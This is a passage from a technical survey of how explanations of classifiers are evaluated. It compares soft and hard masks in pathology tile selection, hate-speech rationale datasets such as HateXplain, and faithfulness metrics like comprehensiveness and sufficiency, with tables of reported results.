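In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) ran this kind of check on nine classifiers and nine datasets. Keeping only the tiles with the most attention lowered the average performance score by 0.078, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing those tiles and keeping the rest lowered it by only 0.033. So the most attended tiles were not quite enough to preserve performance, and the classifiers mostly didn't need them. A different choice of tiles might be enough.

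### Adding a selector to a finished classifier

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, looked for such tiles without changing the classifier. Their method, FOCI, adds a selector with about 130,000 parameters that gives each tile a score. During training, the frozen classifier processes the selected tiles and the remaining tiles separately. If $X$ is the set of tile vectors, $z$ the mask and $p_y(f(\cdot))$ the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the selector aims for

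$$p_y(f(z\odot X))\ge 0.9,\qquad p_y(f((1-z)\odot X))\le 0.2$$

The selected tiles should be enough for a confident answer, and the remaining tiles should not support the same answer. An additional, smaller penalty discourages selecting tiles scattered across the slide.

The classifier can't learn a code from the selector, as L2X's predictor did, because only the selector changes during training. Freezing the classifier also protected accuracy. When Jung and colleagues trained both together in a pilot run, performance on validation slides fell by more than 15 percentage points within two epochs.

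Jung and colleagues test a ranking of tiles by revealing the tiles to the classifier one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. They record how many tiles it takes for the classifier to predict the correct class with at least 90 per cent confidence, up to a maximum of 256. The average count includes only slides that reach this threshold, so it has to be read alongside the share of slides that do. When they removed one of the two training terms that reward correct, confident answers from the selected tiles, the average fell to 1.5 tiles, but only 34 per cent of slides reached the threshold.

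The revealed tiles form a hard subset, but the classifier still weights them unequally, so the test involves truncation without flattening. Truncation can be severe in attention pooling. If a tile had 2 per cent of the weight on the full slide, revealing it alone gives it all the weight, a truncation loss of 5.6 bits. The classifier may still give the same answer, even though its input is now that one tile instead of a weighted average over the whole slide.

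### Soft gates in training, whole tiles in the test

Jung and colleagues tried two ways of training the selector. The soft version gives every tile a random gate between 0 and 1:

$$z_i=\sigma\left(\frac{a_i+\log\epsilon_i-\log(1-\epsilon_i)}{T}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the selector's score, $\epsilon_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $T$ is the temperature, set to 0.5. The program multiplies each tile's vector by its gate. Every tile stays in the input, but a low gate shrinks the tile's vector.

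Suppose a slide has 1,024 tiles, 32 with a gate of 1 and 992 with a gate of 0.05. The low gates add up to 49.6, while the open ones add up to only 32. The selector can then do well in training because of weak contributions from hundreds of tiles, which disappear when the test shows the classifier only a few tiles. Some classifiers also rescale vectors internally, which can restore much of a weakened tile's strength.

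Soft gates can leave less outside the selection. *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026), an earlier method that trains the classifier and selector together, reduced the average gate to 0.002 on lung cancer slides. With about 6,000 tiles per slide, the gates add up to the equivalent of only about 12 fully open ones.

The hard version of FOCI keeps exactly 32 tiles in every training step and uses a straight-through gradient. Jung and colleagues compared the two versions on lung cancer slides with TransMIL, a transformer that lets tiles exchange information before it predicts:

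| How the tiles were ranked | Tiles needed for 90% confidence | Slides that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| TransMIL's own ranking | 7.33 | 91.7% |
| Selector without the selection losses | 7.60 | 93.8% |
| Selector trained with soft gates | 8.03 | 87.1% |
| Selector trained with exactly 32 tiles | 3.21 | 90.1% |

The soft version did worse than using no trained selector, while the hard version more than halved the number of tiles. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch in mask size. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't report how well the soft gates preserved the classifier's answers, so the soft-to-hard gap is unknown. The soft version also had random noise and an extra penalty that the hard version lacked.

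Li and Su measured the gap more directly on breast tissue slides, using a different selector trained alongside its classifier. With a basic selector, predictions using soft gates differed from predictions using the selected subset by 0.055. Adding a penalty on the average gate reduced the difference to 0.011, which supports the idea that open gates outside the selection cause much of the gap.

FOCI's hard version still has a smaller mismatch between training and test. It replaces unselected vectors with zeros in training but removes them in the test. In the attention formula that Jung and colleagues give for ABMIL, a vector of zeros gets a score of 0, whose exponential is 1. If 32 selected tiles each score 3 and 992 zeroed tiles score 0, the zeroed tiles receive 61 per cent of the attention in training and none in the test.

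An older experiment on face recognition shows that converting a soft mask to a hard one can cost very little. Qiu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features*, trained a network to recognise faces partly hidden by objects such as scarves and sunglasses. A sigmoid mask weakens the internal features that the object has corrupted. After training, they replaced each mask value with 1 if it reached a threshold and with 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of photograph pairs that the network correctly judged to show the same person or different people:

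| Mask | Clear faces | Partly hidden faces |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 99.38 | 94.70 |
| Threshold 0.30 | 99.38 | 94.17 |
| Threshold 0.40 | 99.42 | 94.35 |
| Threshold 0.50 | 99.30 | 93.83 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 96.62 | 87.32 |

Qiu and colleagues write that soft masks were best on both sets, but a threshold of 0.40 beat them on clear faces by about two of the 6,000 test pairs. On partly hidden faces, soft masks beat the best threshold by 0.3 points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that weakening corrupted features is better than removing them because they may still contain a little useful information.

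That remaining information helps recognition but would be leakage in an explanation. A test that reveals only a few tiles is also much more demanding, because the face masks had no fixed size and a low threshold could keep most of the features.

### Which classifiers needed only a few tiles

Jung and colleagues applied the hard version of FOCI to seven classifiers and three tasks. The tasks were to distinguish two types of lung cancer (1,043 slides), to separate the most common type of breast cancer from the others (1,126 slides), and to detect prostate cancer (10,615 slides). For most classifiers, the baseline ranked tiles by the model's own attention scores. TransMIL has no such scores, so they ranked its tiles by how similar each tile's final vector was to the vector that summarises the slide.

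The table gives the average number of tiles needed for 90 per cent confidence, first with the classifier's own ranking and then with FOCI's:

| Classifier | Lung | Breast | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 7.33 → 3.21 | 5.65 → 3.86 | 16.50 → 10.62 |
| ACMIL | 6.08 → 1.79 | 3.39 → 2.25 | 4.78 → 3.09 |
| ABMIL | 2.65 → 1.52 | 1.10 → 3.21 | 4.08 → 5.37 |
| CLAM-SB | 2.09 → 1.57 | 1.17 → 4.16 | 4.89 → 4.81 |
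| AttriMIL | 3.21 → 2.16 | 3.52 → 6.79 | 3.25 → 4.35 |
| ASMIL | 1.36 → 4.16 | 15.83 → 12.81 | 11.20 → 27.35 |
| MHIM-MIL | 2.77 → 3.63 | 12.20 → 14.94 | 5.30 → 6.25 |

FOCI shortened the lists on all three tasks only for TransMIL and ACMIL, which combines several sets of attention weights. ABMIL, CLAM-SB and AttriMIL needed fewer tiles on lung slides but more on breast slides. FOCI usually lengthened the lists for ASMIL and MHIM-MIL, which already select tiles during their own training.

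Jung and colleagues conclude that compact explanations are not available for every classifier, but their results support only the narrower claim that a new selector does not always find a shorter list of tiles than the classifier's own ranking. On breast slides, ABMIL needed only 1.1 tiles on average when they were ranked by its own attention, so FOCI could improve almost nothing. With the better of the two rankings, ACMIL, ABMIL, CLAM-SB and AttriMIL all needed fewer than five tiles on every task.

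Small subsets were hardest to find for MHIM-MIL on breast slides. Only 60 per cent of the slides reached the threshold within 256 tiles, and those that did needed about 12. In most other cases, between 80 and 97 per cent of slides reached it. The number of tiles needed also varied widely between slides, which the averages don't show. TransMIL needed one FOCI tile for one lung slide and 103 for another, where the tissue was in several fragments.

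TransMIL's improvement may partly reflect a weak baseline. On lung slides, its own stand-in ranking needed 7.33 tiles, close to the 7.60 needed by a selector without the selection losses. That selector presumably had little to learn from, so TransMIL's ranking may be hardly better than an arbitrary order.

These counts also depend on the correct label, which the selector used in training. If the classifier misdiagnoses a slide, tiles that lead it to the right diagnosis do not explain its mistake. Jung and colleagues therefore repeated the TransMIL test using the class the classifier had predicted. The counts with FOCI were similar, at 3.5 tiles for lung, 4.2 for breast and 10.8 for prostate.

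### The prediction that the tiles preserve

On a large slide, FOCI first keeps only the 1,024 tiles with the longest vectors, and the classifier's "full" prediction comes from those. *CHARTER* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, measured how far this step moves the prediction from the whole-slide prediction. For distinguishing the two types of lung cancer, the average shift was 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the classifier. For predicting a mutation in the gene TP53, it was 16 to 23 points.

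A shift of that size can reverse a comparison between methods. *CHARTER* compared two ways of choosing the 1,024 tiles, by vector length and at random, and then drew 32 tiles from each set. For TP53 with ABMIL, the subsets from the random method preserved the whole-slide prediction 19 percentage points more often. But when each subset's prediction was compared with the one from its own 1,024 tiles, the two matched 19 points more often for vector length. Four of the paper's 15 comparisons reversed in this way. The lung results for FOCI are probably a fair guide to whole-slide predictions, but its lists may not preserve those predictions on other tasks.

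### Enough tiles, but not the only ones

Jung and colleagues also checked how well TransMIL separated the classes across all test slides when it had only 32 tiles from each. They measured this with AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

| Task | Up to 1,024 tiles | 32 random tiles | 32 tiles chosen by FOCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| Breast | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
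| Prostate | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.945 |

On lung slides, random tiles did slightly better than the chosen ones. Much of the tissue evidently contains similar evidence, so a set of tiles that preserves the classifier's answer may be no better than many others. On breast slides, a variant of FOCI that chose about 30 tiles, depending on the size of the slide, matched the AUC from using all the tiles.

Removing the chosen tiles gives further evidence of this redundancy. On lung slides, about three of FOCI's tiles were enough to make TransMIL confident, but removing the top 32 lowered its confidence in the correct class by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. Removing 256, at least a quarter of the tiles, lowered it by 4.6 points. FOCI was trained to choose tiles so that the remaining ones would give the correct class a probability of at most 20 per cent, but in this test the probability evidently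 stayed well above that. Removing the top 256 tiles ranked by ABMIL's own attention had a larger effect on ABMIL, lowering its confidence by 11.6 points.

A slide can also have many sufficient subsets even when randomly chosen tiles are rarely sufficient. Li and Su studied an ABMIL classifier that sorts breast tissue into seven classes. They counted a subset as sufficient if it preserved the predicted class and lowered that class's probability by no more than 0.05. On 73 per cent of validation slides, they found at least two sufficient subsets of eight tiles with no tile in common. Random selection found two such subsets on fewer than 1 per cent of slides.

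When all the tiles are present, the classifier may use both subsets or rely mainly on one. The reveal test cannot distinguish these cases, because it changes what the classifier receives. So even if a pathologist finds the eight listed tiles unconvincing, the classifier may still have had better evidence elsewhere on the slide.

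## Hate-speech highlights: scoring soft and hard explanations

*HateXplain* (2020) introduced the first hate-speech benchmark in which the people who labelled each post also highlighted the words behind their decision. Three annotators labelled each of its roughly 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as normal, offensive or hate speech. One annotator's highlights are a hard mask. The share of annotators who marked a word is an inclusion probability, the chance that the word is in the mask of an annotator chosen at random.

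### Combining the highlights of three people

Suppose one annotator marks words 1 and 2 of a post, another marks words 1 and 3, and the last marks only word 1. The inclusion probabilities are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and they sum to 5/3, the average number of marked words. A researcher can turn them into a single explanation in several ways:

| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
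| Shares divided by their sum | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average of the three normalised masks | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the sum gives word 1 a weight of 0.6 because three of the five marks are on it. Every mark counts equally, so annotators who highlight more words have more influence. Averaging the normalised masks gives every annotator equal influence. Word 1 then has a weight of 2/3, which is the chance of picking it if we choose an annotator at random and then choose one of their highlighted words at random. The two methods agree when everyone highlights the same number of words.

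*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints a real post about immigration on which three annotators marked six, eight and five words. Two of them marked "illegal" and two marked "liberal", so dividing each word's marks by the total of 19 gives both words a weight of 0.105. Dividing each annotator's marks by the number of words they marked, then averaging across annotators, gives 0.122 to "illegal" and 0.097 to "liberal". The weights differ because the person who marked eight words, and whose marks therefore count least, chose "liberal" but not "illegal". A majority vote keeps six words, and the union keeps nine.

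According to *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), the procedure for HateXplain averages the annotators' masks and applies a softmax, which gives some weight to words that nobody marked. If the post in the example has ten words, a softmax at a temperature of 1 gives word 1 a weight of 0.22, words 2 and 3 a weight of 0.11 each, and the seven unmarked words a combined weight of 0.56. A temperature of 0.2 reduces the unmarked words' combined weight to 0.04 but raises word 1's weight to 0.89. No temperature gives the three marked words weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For normal posts, the procedure ignores the highlights and gives every word the same weight, so a post with no evidence of hate gets the same target as a post on which every annotator highlighted every word.

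For its majority vote, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who highlighted anything marked it. When only two annotators gave highlights, the majority mask is the same as the union, because a word needs only one of them to mark it.

### Training a classifier on the highlights

Muscato and colleagues tested whether classifiers benefit from learning the annotators' disagreements instead of a majority vote. They used the English dataset HateXplain and the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain, which contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts labelled as offensive or not. Annotator agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.49 for the English highlights and 0.62 for the Portuguese ones. For the labels, it was 0.42 in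 English and 0.75 in Portuguese.

They trained versions of BERT with two existing methods. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the human highlights, then trains it to classify posts. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains both skills together. It adds a penalty for the difference between the highlights and the weights of one attention head:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+10\,L_{\text{rationale}}$$

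In its original form, SRA penalises the mean squared difference between the attention weights and the majority mask. Because the weights sum to one, the closest they can get to a mask of *k* words is the normalised mask. SRA therefore trains attention to spread evenly over the highlighted words, even though the mask itself contains only zeros and ones.

For the soft versions, Muscato and colleagues replaced the majority label with the distribution of the annotators' labels, and the majority mask with the share of annotators who highlighted each word. They also tried intermediate versions that kept the majority label but used the union of the highlights, a random sample of words or the whole post.

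On the immigration post, SRA trained on majority masks listed exactly the six majority words, and a soft version listed exactly the nine words that at least one annotator had marked. Muscato and colleagues see this as a sign that soft training captures more of the diversity in human explanations. But the nine-word list doesn't distinguish "immigration", which all three annotators marked, from "culture", which only one marked. The soft model also gave a probability of 0.7 to "offensive", a label only one of the three annotators had chosen.

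### Deleting the highlighted words

To measure faithfulness rather than agreement with annotators, researchers often use two scores from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human highlights. If $x$ is the text, $R$ the selected words and $\hat y$ the class the model predicts from the full text, the scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus R)$$

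$$\text{sufficiency}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid R)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the selected words are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the selected words remain, so a low score is good. Sufficiency resembles the communication success rate, except that the original model predicts from the selected words.

In the film review, suppose the predictor applies a sigmoid to the pooled value of 1.05, which gives a probability of 0.74 for "favourable". With only "slow" and "superb", the model rescales their weights and gets 0.75, so sufficiency is about −0.01. Without them, "start" and "ending" give 0.68, so comprehensiveness is 0.06. Removing "superb" alone would lower the probability to 0.29, for a comprehensiveness of 0.45. The two-word explanation has lower comprehensiveness because it also includes "slow", which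 reduced the probability of "favourable".

As in the test on pathology tiles, these scores measure the effect of truncation but not of flattening. An explanation that gives "slow" and "superb" weights of 0.30 and 0.50 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.45 and 0.46.

To score soft weights, DeYoung and colleagues keep the top *k* words, where *k* is the average length of the human highlights in that dataset. They also average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, which takes account of the words' order but not the sizes of their weights. On film reviews, attention ranked the human highlights higher than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1. But deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention's. On a fact-checking dataset, deleting words in order of attention lowered confidence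 by 0.037, hardly more than the 0.034 for a random order.

### Deleting part of every word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that such tests treat all the selected words as equally important and ignore the rest. Their soft versions delete part of every word instead. A word reaches the model as a vector $x_i$, a list of several hundred numbers. If the explanation gives the word a score of $a_i$, the program keeps each of those numbers with probability $a_i$ and sets the others to zero:

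$$x_i'=x_i\odot e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(a_i)$$

If a word's vector has 768 numbers and its score is 0.3, the program keeps about 230 of them to measure sufficiency. To measure comprehensiveness, it keeps each number with probability $1-a_i$, so the most important words lose the most numbers.

Zhao and Aletras also rescale the results. Let $D$ be the fall in the predicted class's probability after a change to the input, counted as zero if the probability rises, and let $D_0$ be the fall when every vector is zero. Their formulas simplify to

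$$\text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{D(\text{important parts removed})}{D_0}$$

$$\text{soft sufficiency}=1-\frac{D(\text{important parts kept})}{D_0}$$

A high score is good for both, unlike in ERASER. The soft scores depend on the size of every weight, including the small ones that a top-k list drops, so they can distinguish the two explanations of "slow" and "superb" above.

The results of random deletion also depend on how the scores are scaled, because it treats each word's score as the probability of keeping each number that represents the word. The hard mask (1, 0, 1, 0) keeps both selected words intact, as the hard test would. The normalised mask (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) selects the same words but deletes half of each on average. Attention weights sum to one, so without rescaling they would preserve only about one word's worth of numbers from a 200-word review.

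Neither kind of score detects which words the selector chose together, because the soft test deletes each word's numbers independently. If a program used the shares from the three-annotator example to keep or drop each whole word independently, it would keep all three one time in nine, even though no annotator marked all three.

Zhao and Aletras compared the hard and soft scores by counting how often each rated a real explanation above a random one for the same text. Across four tasks and five explanation methods, soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9 per cent of the time and the hard version 39.4 per cent. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2 and 34.9 per cent. The soft scores did better but were still close to chance. The test treats ties as failures, and counting every rise in probability as zero can create ties, which may explain some of the figures below 50 per cent. The test also relies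 on real explanations being more faithful than random ones, and DeYoung and colleagues' fact-checking result suggests that this is not always true for attention.

### Where hard and soft scores disagree

Muscato and colleagues scored every classifier with both soft and hard measures. Their soft version multiplies each word's vector by its score instead of deleting random parts of the vector. They report sufficiency as a fall in confidence, so lower is again better. The table gives their results on the English posts. Labels such as "Soft, MSE" name the formula used in training to compare the model's output with the soft targets.

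| Classifier and training target | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority | 0.479 | 0.652 | 0.067 | 0.145 |
| MRP, union | 0.421 | 0.578 | 0.099 | 0.197 |
| MRP, soft, MSE | 0.260 | 0.475 | 0.293 | 0.092 |
| MRP, soft, KL | 0.370 | 0.513 | 0.095 | 0.165 |
| SRA, majority | 0.417 | 0.442 | −0.013 | 0.283 |
| SRA, union | 0.428 | 0.509 | −0.031 | 0.289 |
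| SRA, random words | 0.380 | 0.510 | −0.010 | 0.231 |
| SRA, soft, cross-entropy | 0.332 | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.337 |
| SRA, soft, KL | 0.406 | 0.386 | −0.033 | 0.334 |
| Original HateXplain model | 0.424 | 0.421 | 0.160 | 0.411 |

Every SRA classifier beats every MRP classifier on hard sufficiency, and the reverse is true for soft sufficiency. The MRP model trained with MSE has the worst hard sufficiency of the ten classifiers and the best soft sufficiency. The correlation between hard and soft sufficiency is −0.46. Ten classifiers are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but close agreement is unlikely. For comprehensiveness, the correlation is 0.41. On the Portuguese comments, the correlations are −0.21 for sufficiency and 0.01 for comprehensiveness.

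The reversal may come from the spread of MRP's attention, which was much less concentrated than the other models' on the English posts. If a program rescales scores so that the highest is close to 1, widely spread scores keep more of the text in the sufficiency test and remove more of it in the comprehensiveness test, which improves both results. BERT's normalising layers could also restore much of a weakened vector's strength, as an image classifier can with dimmed pixels. The Portuguese results fit this explanation less well, because the MRP model trained on majority masks had widely spread attention but poor soft scores. The concentration figures are also doubtful, since one is negative, which is impossible for the index that Muscato and colleagues cite.

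Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer training targets score better on both hard and soft measures. In English, a soft or intermediate target gave the best result on five of the seven measures of plausibility and faithfulness, but in Portuguese, where the annotators agreed more, majority masks were best on five. Softer targets also had more chances to give the best result, since only two classifiers in each language were trained on majority masks. The soft versions changed the labels and the highlights together, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two. The study used only one random seed, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

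Five people also rated 40 of the explanations and often disagreed. One question was whether the highlights reflected what had influenced the model, but the raters, like the volunteers who compared BLA's masks, could judge only plausibility.

### How much of the text survives

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) argue that soft scores are unfair when two methods keep different amounts of text. They examined Zhao and Shan's (2024) adaptation of the soft test for language models. In this version, each random draw keeps or deletes a word's whole vector, so the test averages over many random hard masks. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores.

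That number varied tenfold between methods for Meta's Llama model on film reviews. Several of the methods below use gradients to score words. Huang and Chan developed Grad-ELLM.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
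| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM because they kept the most text. Huang and Chan therefore raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the expected share of words kept equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. They repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 per cent and summarise the results with the area under the curve.

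The correction also removes information about how peaked the scores are. Dividing the film review's attention weights by the largest gives 0.6, 0.1, 1 and 0.3, which would keep two words on average. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become the squares of these numbers, 0.36, 0.01, 1 and 0.09, which would keep about 1.5 words. The correction makes the two sets of scores identical for any target, so the corrected measure cannot show whether lowering the temperature made attention more or less faithful.

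A hard mask causes a different problem because its zeros and ones stay the same when raised to any positive power. A mask that keeps a tenth of the words therefore always keeps a tenth. Huang and Chan avoid this by assuming that all scores are below 1, but the correction cannot make a sparse list and a dense set of weights comparable.

They applied the corrected scores to Llama and Mistral, two language models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, on five datasets. A high score is good for both measures:

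| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

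With the amount of text controlled, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency. The differences from random scores were less clear on comprehensiveness, where attention did slightly worse than random on Llama. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama depends on one question-answering dataset. Without that dataset, its average falls to 0.55, just below attention's 0.57. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose how many model layers to include in Grad-ELLM, separately for each dataset and model.

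On the dataset for which the researchers plot full curves, most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the text remained. The researchers suggest that the models may need more context to do the task, or that the methods put the top words in the wrong order. A useful explanation usually keeps far less than half of the text, so the advantage over random scores is least certain at the lengths that matter most to readers.

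### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests, like the one for L2X's post-hoc accuracy, give the model inputs with pieces missing. Its confidence could therefore fall because a text such as "slow superb" is strange rather than because the missing words are important. Zhao and Aletras expect soft deletion to reduce this problem because no word disappears completely. But a word vector with half its numbers set to zero is also unlike anything in ordinary text, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that their correction does not solve this.

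Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, make the same point about changes to word vectors, though they still use Zhao and Aletras's soft scores to evaluate their own method. They report each score relative to that of random explanations. On a set of factual prompts, last-layer attention did slightly worse than random on average, while their method did much better. Their method rates a word by adding noise to its vector and measuring the effect on the output. This is similar to what the soft scores test, so the comparison may favour their method.

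Another remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* compares classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. For short film-review sentences, the researchers searched every possible list of words of a permitted length for the one with the best score. Ordinary classifiers were 0.9 percentage points more confident when given only the words in the best lists than when given the full sentences, while classifiers that had also trained on incomplete texts were 2.7 points less confident. Deleting the words in the best lists lowered confidence by 56 points in the ordinary classifiers and 49 points in the others.

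A short list may therefore seem good partly because of how ordinary classifiers react to fragments. The ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same on this dataset, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs distort the size of a score more than the comparison between methods. The extra training lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. It also produces a new classifier, so the scores no longer describe the one the researcher set out to explain.
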